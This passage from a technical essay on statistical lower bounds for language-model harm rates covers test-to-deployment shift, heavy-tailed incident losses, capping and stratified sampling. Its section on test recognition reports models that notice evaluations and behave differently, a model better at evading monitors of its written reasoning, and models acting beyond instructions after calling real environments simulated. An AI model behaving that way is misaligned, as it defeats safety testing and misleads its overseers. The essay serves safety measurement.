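Each pair of samples used to estimate m₂ has to come from exactly the same prompt. Pairing two wordings of one template instead can make the Cantelli form false, because ordinary rewording sometimes changes a prompt's harm rate by orders of magnitude. For example, if one of the ten wordings of every template had a harm rate of 0.1 and the other nine had a rate of zero, two different wordings would never both fail, so the estimate of m₂ would be zero instead of 0.001.

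### From the test to the deployment

Even a perfect estimate describes only the prompts in the test distribution. To carry a lower bound over to deployment, the developer needs a limit on how much the test favours any prompt. Let p(x) be the probability of prompt x in the test and d(x) its probability in deployment. If p(x) is at most C times d(x) for every prompt, then d(x) is at least p(x)/C. Adding this up over all prompts with a harm rate above t gives

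**share above t in deployment ≥ (share above t in the test)/C.**

The condition means that a fraction 1/C of deployment traffic follows the test distribution, whatever the rest looks like. For example, suppose a developer certifies that 1.1% of test prompts have a harm rate above 0.005, and that 1% of real traffic follows the test distribution. Then C is 100, and at least 0.011% of deployment prompts have a harm rate above that threshold. On a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, that is at least 275,000 prompts a day, which would produce at least 1,375 harmful outputs on average.

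A few test prompts may never occur in deployment, or may be more than C times rarer there than in the test. If these prompts make up at most a share ε of the test, the developer can subtract ε from the certified share before dividing by C. With a certified share of 1.1%, C = 100 and ε = 0.5%, the deployment bound falls from 0.011% to 0.006%. If ε is 1.1% or more, this method gives no positive bound.

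An upper limit on harm needs the opposite condition, that no prompt is more than C times as likely in deployment as in the test. This is harder to justify because the developer chooses the test but not what users will ask. Kaur points out that without such a condition, a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in deployment, since harmful prompts could be almost absent from the test and make up nearly all real traffic. This mismatch can't make a correctly adjusted lower bound false.

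C is hard to estimate in practice. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the user queries. This is good evidence that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but text similarity doesn't measure how often a prompt occurs. Kaur also notes that the benchmarks may be closer to deliberate attacks, for which no large public collection exists.

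Replaying past conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, should keep C close to 1 for existing kinds of use, but it doesn't help with new ones. OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra on employees' coding tasks and cautions that the results are a better guide to risk inside the company than to risk from outside users.

### When the model recognises the test

Dividing by C corrects for differences in which prompts appear in the test and in deployment, but it assumes that each prompt has the same harm rate in both. This assumption fails if the model recognises a test and behaves differently. Recognition then affects the samples together, so taking more samples from the same test doesn't average out its effect.

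Recent models often recognise tests. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. Apollo Research found written signs of this awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writes that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

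Realistic prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on 54,218 past coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 34 replies (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour. The model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, but these rates aren't directly comparable because several models produced the original traffic. OpenAI puts more weight on a check in which another model tried to pick the real run from each pair. It wrongly chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-6 Astra might still detect differences that the other model missed.

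The effect on a lower bound depends on whether recognising a test makes the model less harmful or more harmful. Suppose the model recognises half of the dangerous prompts in the running example as tests and answers them safely. The measured moments fall to μ = 0.005 and m₂ = 0.0005, and the Paley–Zygmund bound at θ = 0 falls from 10% to 5%, which is weaker but still holds in deployment.

The bound can be false for real use if the model behaves worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may be careless in a test because it believes it is in a toy environment. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether the cybersecurity exercise was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If the model attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are fake, the 12% rate would greatly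 overstate the danger in real use. But a model's belief that its targets are fake doesn't guarantee that its actions are harmless. The institute also notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

A developer can partly allow for this by counting an output as harmful only if the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test. The mean, variance and bound then cover only harmful outputs where the model didn't mention a test. This filter misses cases where the model suspects a test but doesn't write that down. According to OpenAI's overview of GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

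Test recognition does more to weaken clean results. Let h be the probability that a model with an elevated harm rate would recognise the whole test and behave safely throughout. Such a model passes with probability at least h, however long the test is. By Kaur's likelihood ratio, a clean result therefore can't cut the odds of an elevated rate below h times their earlier value. If h is 0.2 and the odds start even, the chance of an elevated rate remains at least about 17% after any number of clean samples. Cutting the odds a hundredfold requires h to be at most 1%, which the developer can't establish from the same test.

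Kaur makes a related argument from information theory. If a model adopts one policy for the whole test, all the samples together carry no more information about its safety than the policy does. To learn more, the developer needs evidence that doesn't come from that policy, such as failures recorded in real use.

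## What heavy tails do to the bound

A tail is heavy when rare extreme values supply much of the mean or variance. For some quantities that matter for AI safety, such as the damage an incident causes, a heavy tail can make the variance infinite, which reduces the Paley–Zygmund bound to zero. For harm rates, whose variance is always finite, the danger is that a test misses the tail altogether.

### Why a harm rate has a finite variance

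Because Q lies between 0 and 1, Q² is never larger than Q. Averaging over prompts gives m₂ ≤ μ, so

**σ² = m₂ − μ² ≤ μ(1 − μ).**

The variance reaches this limit only if each prompt produces harm either always or never. In the running example, the limit is 0.0099 and the variance is 0.0009.

A heavy tail can lower the Paley–Zygmund bound, (1 − θ)²μ²/m₂, to (1 − θ)²μ but no further, because m₂ is at most μ. If the mean harm rate is one in a million, that value may be too low to be of much use.

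### Damage per incident

Damage has no such ceiling. One harmful reply might cost a company a small refund, and another might help someone shut down a power grid. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but warns that the data are noisy. Over a similar period, the largest losses seem to have grown. In 2022, an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false AI search results that it blamed for losing it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The paper warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed, with rare disasters making up most of the expected cost.

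Losses from cyber incidents already look like this. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) estimates a median loss of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million, about 160 times as much. The mean is above the 90th percentile, $6.4 million, so more than nine incidents in ten cost less than the average.

The usual model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of incidents with damage above x is proportional to x^(−a). Here a is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. The variance is finite only if a is above 2, and the mean only if a is above 1. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) estimated the index for cyber losses between 2008 and 2020 and found values below 1 across most business sectors and types of risk, which would make even the mean infinite.

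Every real loss is finite, and no finite dataset can prove that a mean is infinite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that its own examples cannot prove an infinite mean, even though infinite-mean models fit better there than finite-mean ones. In practice, a fitted model with an infinite mean or variance is a warning that the average will depend on events larger than any in the data.

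### The number of tries until the first failure

T, the number of times a user has to try a random prompt until it produces harm, also has no upper limit. For a prompt with harm rate Q, the average of T is 1/Q, so the average over all prompts is E[1/Q]. If Q follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, its density near zero is proportional to q^(α−1). Multiplying by 1/q gives q^(α−2), whose integral near zero is infinite when α is 1 or less, so the average of T is infinite too. For α above 1, the average is (α + β − 1)/(α − 1).

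For the Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, half of all prompts fail within 18 tries, but the average number of tries is infinite, so a measured average depends almost entirely on when the tester stops. A tester who gives up on each prompt after 100 tries would average about 40 tries per prompt. With a limit of 1,000 tries the average would be about 172, and with a limit of a million it would be about 11,200.

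The variance of T is infinite when α is 2 or less, as it was in every fit in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, where α was at most 1.44. In a finite set of prompts with rates above zero, the average of 1/Q is finite, but the safest few prompts may account for nearly all of it.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, work out what this means for a tester with a fixed budget. They experiment on coding, maths and reasoning problems, but the same mathematics applies to harmful requests. If α is below 1, which they report is the more common case for language models, and the tester stays with each prompt until it fails, the number of failing prompts found grows only as the budget to the power α. With α = 0.4, ten times the budget finds about 2.5 times as many. If the tester instead tries each prompt once, sets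 aside those that fail and returns to the others later, the number grows in proportion to the budget while fresh prompts remain. With the same Beta distribution, this second method takes 1/μ = 11 tries per failing prompt. It finds the easy failures first, so it gives little information about the prompts that rarely fail.

None of this affects the two-moment bound on harm rates, since a very large T belongs to a very safe prompt.

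### An inequality for infinite variance

If the damage has infinite variance, its second moment is also infinite, so the Paley–Zygmund inequality gives a lower bound of zero. A lower power of the damage may still have a finite mean. Medina-Espinosa and Moreno Flores (2023) prove a version of the inequality for any power p above 1 in *Directed Polymers in Complex-Valued Random Environments on the Tree*, a paper on a model from physics.

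Let X be the damage from a random incident. As in the original proof, incidents with damage above θE[X] contribute at least (1 − θ)E[X] to the mean. The next step replaces the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with Hölder's, which states that, for non-negative X and Y, E[XY] is at most (E[X^p])^(1/p) × (E[Y^r])^(1/r), where 1/p + 1/r = 1. Let Y be 1 for incidents above the threshold and 0 for the rest, and let P be the share above it. Then E[Y^r] is P, and 1/r is (p − 1)/p, so

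(1 − θ)E[X] ≤ (E[X^p])^(1/p) × P^((p−1)/p).

Raising both sides to the power p/(p − 1) and rearranging gives

**P(X > θE[X]) ≥ [(1 − θ)E[X]]^(p/(p−1)) / (E[X^p])^(1/(p−1)).**

At p = 2 this is the Paley–Zygmund bound. If damage has a finite mean but infinite variance, p must be between 1 and 2.

Take a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5 and a minimum of 1, where the unit might be $100,000. The mean is 1.5/0.5 = 3, and the average of X^p is 1.5/(1.5 − p) for any p below 1.5. At p = 1.25 that average is 6. For damage above half the mean, the formula gives

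(0.5 × 3)⁵/6⁴ = 7.59/1,296 ≈ 0.6%.

The true share is 1.5^(−1.5), or 54%. Choosing the best power, about 1.31, only raises the bound to 0.7%.

The proof by Medina-Espinosa and Moreno Flores includes a sharper intermediate inequality, which replaces X^p with the p-th power of the excess over the threshold and counts incidents below the threshold as zero. At p = 1.25 this gives a bound of 2.5%, but the developer would need a separate average for every threshold. At p = 2, the Cantelli form avoids this because the mean and variance determine the average squared distance from any point.

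The average of X^p is also hard to estimate. In this example, X^1.25 has a tail index of 1.2, so its variance is infinite. The typical error in its sample average shrinks only in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of incidents, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times as much for a quantity with finite variance.

### Why the order-p bound cannot be certified

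To certify the bound, a developer would need an upper confidence limit on E[X^p]. No amount of data can supply one unless the developer knows a maximum for X. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) shows why, using an event with probability τ and value v/τ. The event adds v to the mean, and v can be as large as we like. If τ is one in a million, a sample of 1,000 incidents has a 99.9% chance of missing the event, and then the data give no information about v.

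*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states a related theorem by Bahadur and Savage. If a quantity has no upper or lower limit, a confidence interval for its mean that is valid for every possible distribution must have infinite average length.

A lower limit on the mean is easier to establish than an upper limit, because unseen damage can only raise the mean. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests that assume only that values are not negative, and these remain valid when the variance is infinite. But the order-p bound also needs an upper limit on E[X^p], which these tests do not provide.

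A developer with a list of individual losses can do much better by counting those above the threshold. If 544 of 1,000 losses exceed 1.5, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share is 51% to 58%, however heavy the tail. The order-p inequality is therefore mainly useful to someone who has only summary figures or is proving a theorem. Harm rates are different because the developer doesn't observe Q directly and has to infer it from repeated outputs.

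### Why the sample variance hides the problem

The variance of a sample is always finite, even when the variance of the underlying distribution is infinite, because it is an average of finitely many finite numbers. *Growth, development, and structural change at the firm-level* (2020) explains that, for a similar family of distributions, the sample variance keeps growing as the sample gets larger.

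In the Pareto example, a typical sample of 1,000 incidents has a second moment of about 50. With the true mean of 3, the Paley–Zygmund formula gives a lower bound of about 4.5% on the probability of damage above 1.5. A typical sample of a million incidents has a second moment of about 500, which lowers the bound to 0.45%. Both figures look like ordinary results and are below the true probability of 54%, but they depend more on the sample size than on the damage.

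Two samples of the same size can also have very different variances, since one very large loss may make up most of the sum of squares. *Beware the Gini Index!* (2021) describes these wild fluctuations between samples as the practical meaning of an infinite variance. A developer can check for them by splitting the data into several parts and comparing their variances.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes another check, the maximum-to-sum plot. For the second moment, the developer squares each loss and divides the largest square by the sum of all the squares, then repeats this as incidents accumulate. If the second moment is finite, the ratio approaches zero. In the Pareto example, the ratio keeps fluctuating because the sum averages only about four times its largest term, however many incidents there are. However, the check can only detect a tail that has begun to appear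 in the data.

### When the test misses the tail

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 always produces harm and every other prompt has a harm rate of one in a million. The mean harm rate is about 0.000101, and 99% of it comes from the always-harmful prompts. The variance is about 0.0001, which is finite and very close to the maximum possible for that mean.

A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90) of including none of the always-harmful ones. In that case, even if the developer could measure every tested prompt's harm rate exactly, the estimated mean would be one in a million, about 100 times too low, and the estimated variance would be zero. The table compares a test that misses them with the whole population, using half the mean as the threshold.

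| | Test that misses the tail | Whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rate | 0.000001 | 0.000101 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Threshold (half the mean) | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 |
| Cantelli floor on the share above it | 100% | 0.0026% |
| True share above it | 100% | 0.01% |
| Harmful replies a day at 2.5 billion messages | 2,500 | 252,500 |

The test's claim about the share of prompts is correct, since every prompt has a harm rate above 0.0000005. The test's inequality must hold for the tested prompts because it uses their exact mean and variance. The only possible error comes from the difference between their shares and the population's, and the limit on that difference doesn't depend on the tail. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the difference is at most about 4.3 percentage points at every threshold at once. The developer can therefore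 conclude that at least 95.7% of prompts have a harm rate above 0.0000005.

Half the true mean is 0.00005, and only 0.01% of prompts exceed it. The developer's threshold of 0.0000005 is 100 times too low because the developer underestimated the mean, and the forecast of total harm is too low by the same factor.

The other 10% of tests overestimate harm. If one of the 1,000 prompts always produces harm, the estimated mean is 0.001, ten times too high, and the forecast is 2.5 million harmful replies a day. The Cantelli floor for harm rates above 0.0005 is 0.025%, although the true share is 0.01%. That error is well within the 4.3 points allowed for sampling. But no test of 1,000 prompts gives a mean close to the true one. The developer would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including even one that always produces harm.

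Even with the true moments, the Paley–Zygmund bound at θ = 0 would be only about 0.01%, although every prompt has a harm rate above zero. The always-harmful prompts dominate both moments, so the other 99.99% barely affect the bound. But the true moments are very informative for high thresholds, where the companion bound would show that at least 0.0099% of prompts have a harm rate of 0.5 or more, which is almost exactly right.

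Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied another quantity with a finite maximum and a heavy tail, the number of deaths in a war. Their data covered 565 conflicts over two thousand years, and the tail looked heavy enough to imply an infinite mean. The true mean must be finite, because a war can't kill more people than are alive. They transformed the death counts to an unbounded scale, fitted the tail there and converted the result back. The resulting mean was at least 1.5 times the sample mean.

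Their method works only if the test results include part of the tail. In the example above, every prompt in a typical test has the same harm rate, so neither a curve fitted to the results nor a maximum-to-sum plot could reveal the always-harmful prompts. Extreme-value forecasts have the same weakness, and Jones and colleagues suggest updating them during deployment, when new queries can show whether the original test captured the tail.

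### Capping the damage

One remedy for an infinite variance is to count damage above a chosen cap as equal to the cap. For the Pareto example with cap c, the mean becomes 3 − 2/√c and the second moment becomes 4√c − 3. A cap above 1.5 doesn't change which incidents exceed 1.5, so the resulting bound also holds for the original damage.

| Cap | Mean of capped damage | Cantelli floor on the share above 1.5 | Part of the true mean left out |
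|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 20% | 33% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 16% | 21% |
| 100 | 2.80 | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.94 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| None | 3.00 | 0% | 0% |

Every cap in the table gives a better result than the order-p inequality with its best power. Capping also makes certification possible. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that a known finite range is enough to avoid the restriction Bahadur and Savage found. The developer can divide the capped damage by the cap and then apply the confidence limits used for harm rates.

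The last column shows the drawback of capping. A low cap gives a strong bound on how often moderate damage occurs, but it leaves out the disasters that may matter most. Raising the cap includes more of those disasters but weakens the bound.

Insurers cap their own losses by contract. Trout and colleagues expect them to handle some of the risk from AI agents through exclusions and sub-limits, which are lower maximum payments for particular kinds of loss. These terms make the insurer's costs predictable, but others still bear the rest of the damage. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion, and they propose other arrangements for these, including government backstops.

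A cap on damage does nothing for the missed tail in the previous example, because a harm rate already has a maximum of 1.

### Stating thresholds as absolute numbers

Shalizi avoids the error in the threshold by writing the Paley–Zygmund bound with a fixed threshold instead of a fraction of the mean. The mathematics is the same, but the form affects what readers conclude from a result. If the mean later turns out to be 100 times higher, the claim that at least 95% of prompts have a harm rate above 0.0000005 stays true, while the claim that at least 95% have a rate above half the mean becomes false.

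Absolute numbers are also easier to compare with safety standards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites the US aviation regulator's requirement that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. This standard limits the frequency of a defined event, so checking it doesn't require an average over all possible damage. The paper also recommends statements about expected annual damage, such as whether it will exceed $1 billion. Those are much harder to support when the tail is heavy, because the expected damage may depend on events nobody has yet observed.

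A developer who fixes a threshold in advance may get no positive lower bound. For example, if the threshold is a harm rate of 0.01, the test that missed the tail gives none, because its estimated mean is far below 0.01.

A threshold applied to each prompt or incident can also miss harm that adds up across many of them. In the example, prompts with a harm rate of one in a million would produce about 2,500 harmful replies a day, though each prompt would fall below almost any threshold a regulator might set. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found the same weakness in rules for reporting AI incidents. At the peak of one episode, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. The whole episode rated 4 or 5 on the paper's severity scale, though each image might rate only 2 or 3. The paper cites a better model in EU rules that require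 financial firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause. A developer could likewise report a total for each kind of harm alongside the share of prompts above the threshold.

### Sampling suspect prompts more heavily

To find a tail that the sample missed, the developer has to test more of the prompts in it. In stratified sampling, the developer divides prompts into groups, samples each separately and weights the results by each group's share of traffic. Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to unfinished replies, drawing more samples from those that look likely to become harmful.

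Suppose all the always-harmful prompts in the example concern one subject, which makes up 1% of traffic, so one in 100 prompts on that subject is always harmful. If the developer takes 500 of the 1,000 test prompts from that subject, the chance that the test includes no always-harmful prompts falls from 90% to 0.7%. The standard error of the estimated mean falls from about three times the true mean to 44% of it.

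Stratifying also improves the bound. The developer can calculate a floor for each group and average the floors, weighting each by its group's share of traffic. Outside the suspect subject, every prompt has the same harm rate, so the variance is zero and the Cantelli form gives 100% for any threshold below one in a million. At a threshold of 0.0000005, the combined floor computed from the true moments is 99%, compared with 0.01% when the groups are pooled.

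These gains depend on choosing the right groups. If the always-harmful prompts are all outside the suspect subject, only 500 of the test prompts could be among them, and the chance of missing them rises to 95%. The forecast of total harm also depends on the weights. If the suspect subject makes up 2% of traffic but is weighted at 1%, the forecast will be about half of what it should be.

An automated search can help when the developer doesn't know where to look. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes RareTrap, a method that moves in stages towards prompts with more severe responses and estimates their probability under a stated prompt distribution. The paper claims accuracy only over the range of probabilities it could check, a sensible limit for any tail estimate. It also warns that ties, where different prompts receive the same severity score, can bias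 the results. In the example, if the score were the harm rate, all but one prompt in 10,000 would tie, and the scores couldn't guide the search towards the dangerous ones.

Some statistical methods that work well for heavy tails would make this problem worse. The median-of-means estimator divides the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) shows that it can estimate a mean even when the variance is infinite, provided that the quantity raised to some power greater than one has a finite average. But if a developer tested 100,000 prompts from the example in 100 blocks of 1,000, about 90 blocks would contain no always-harmful prompt, so the median would be one in a million, 100 times too low. The ordinary average would include about ten such prompts and have a standard error of only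 about 31%.
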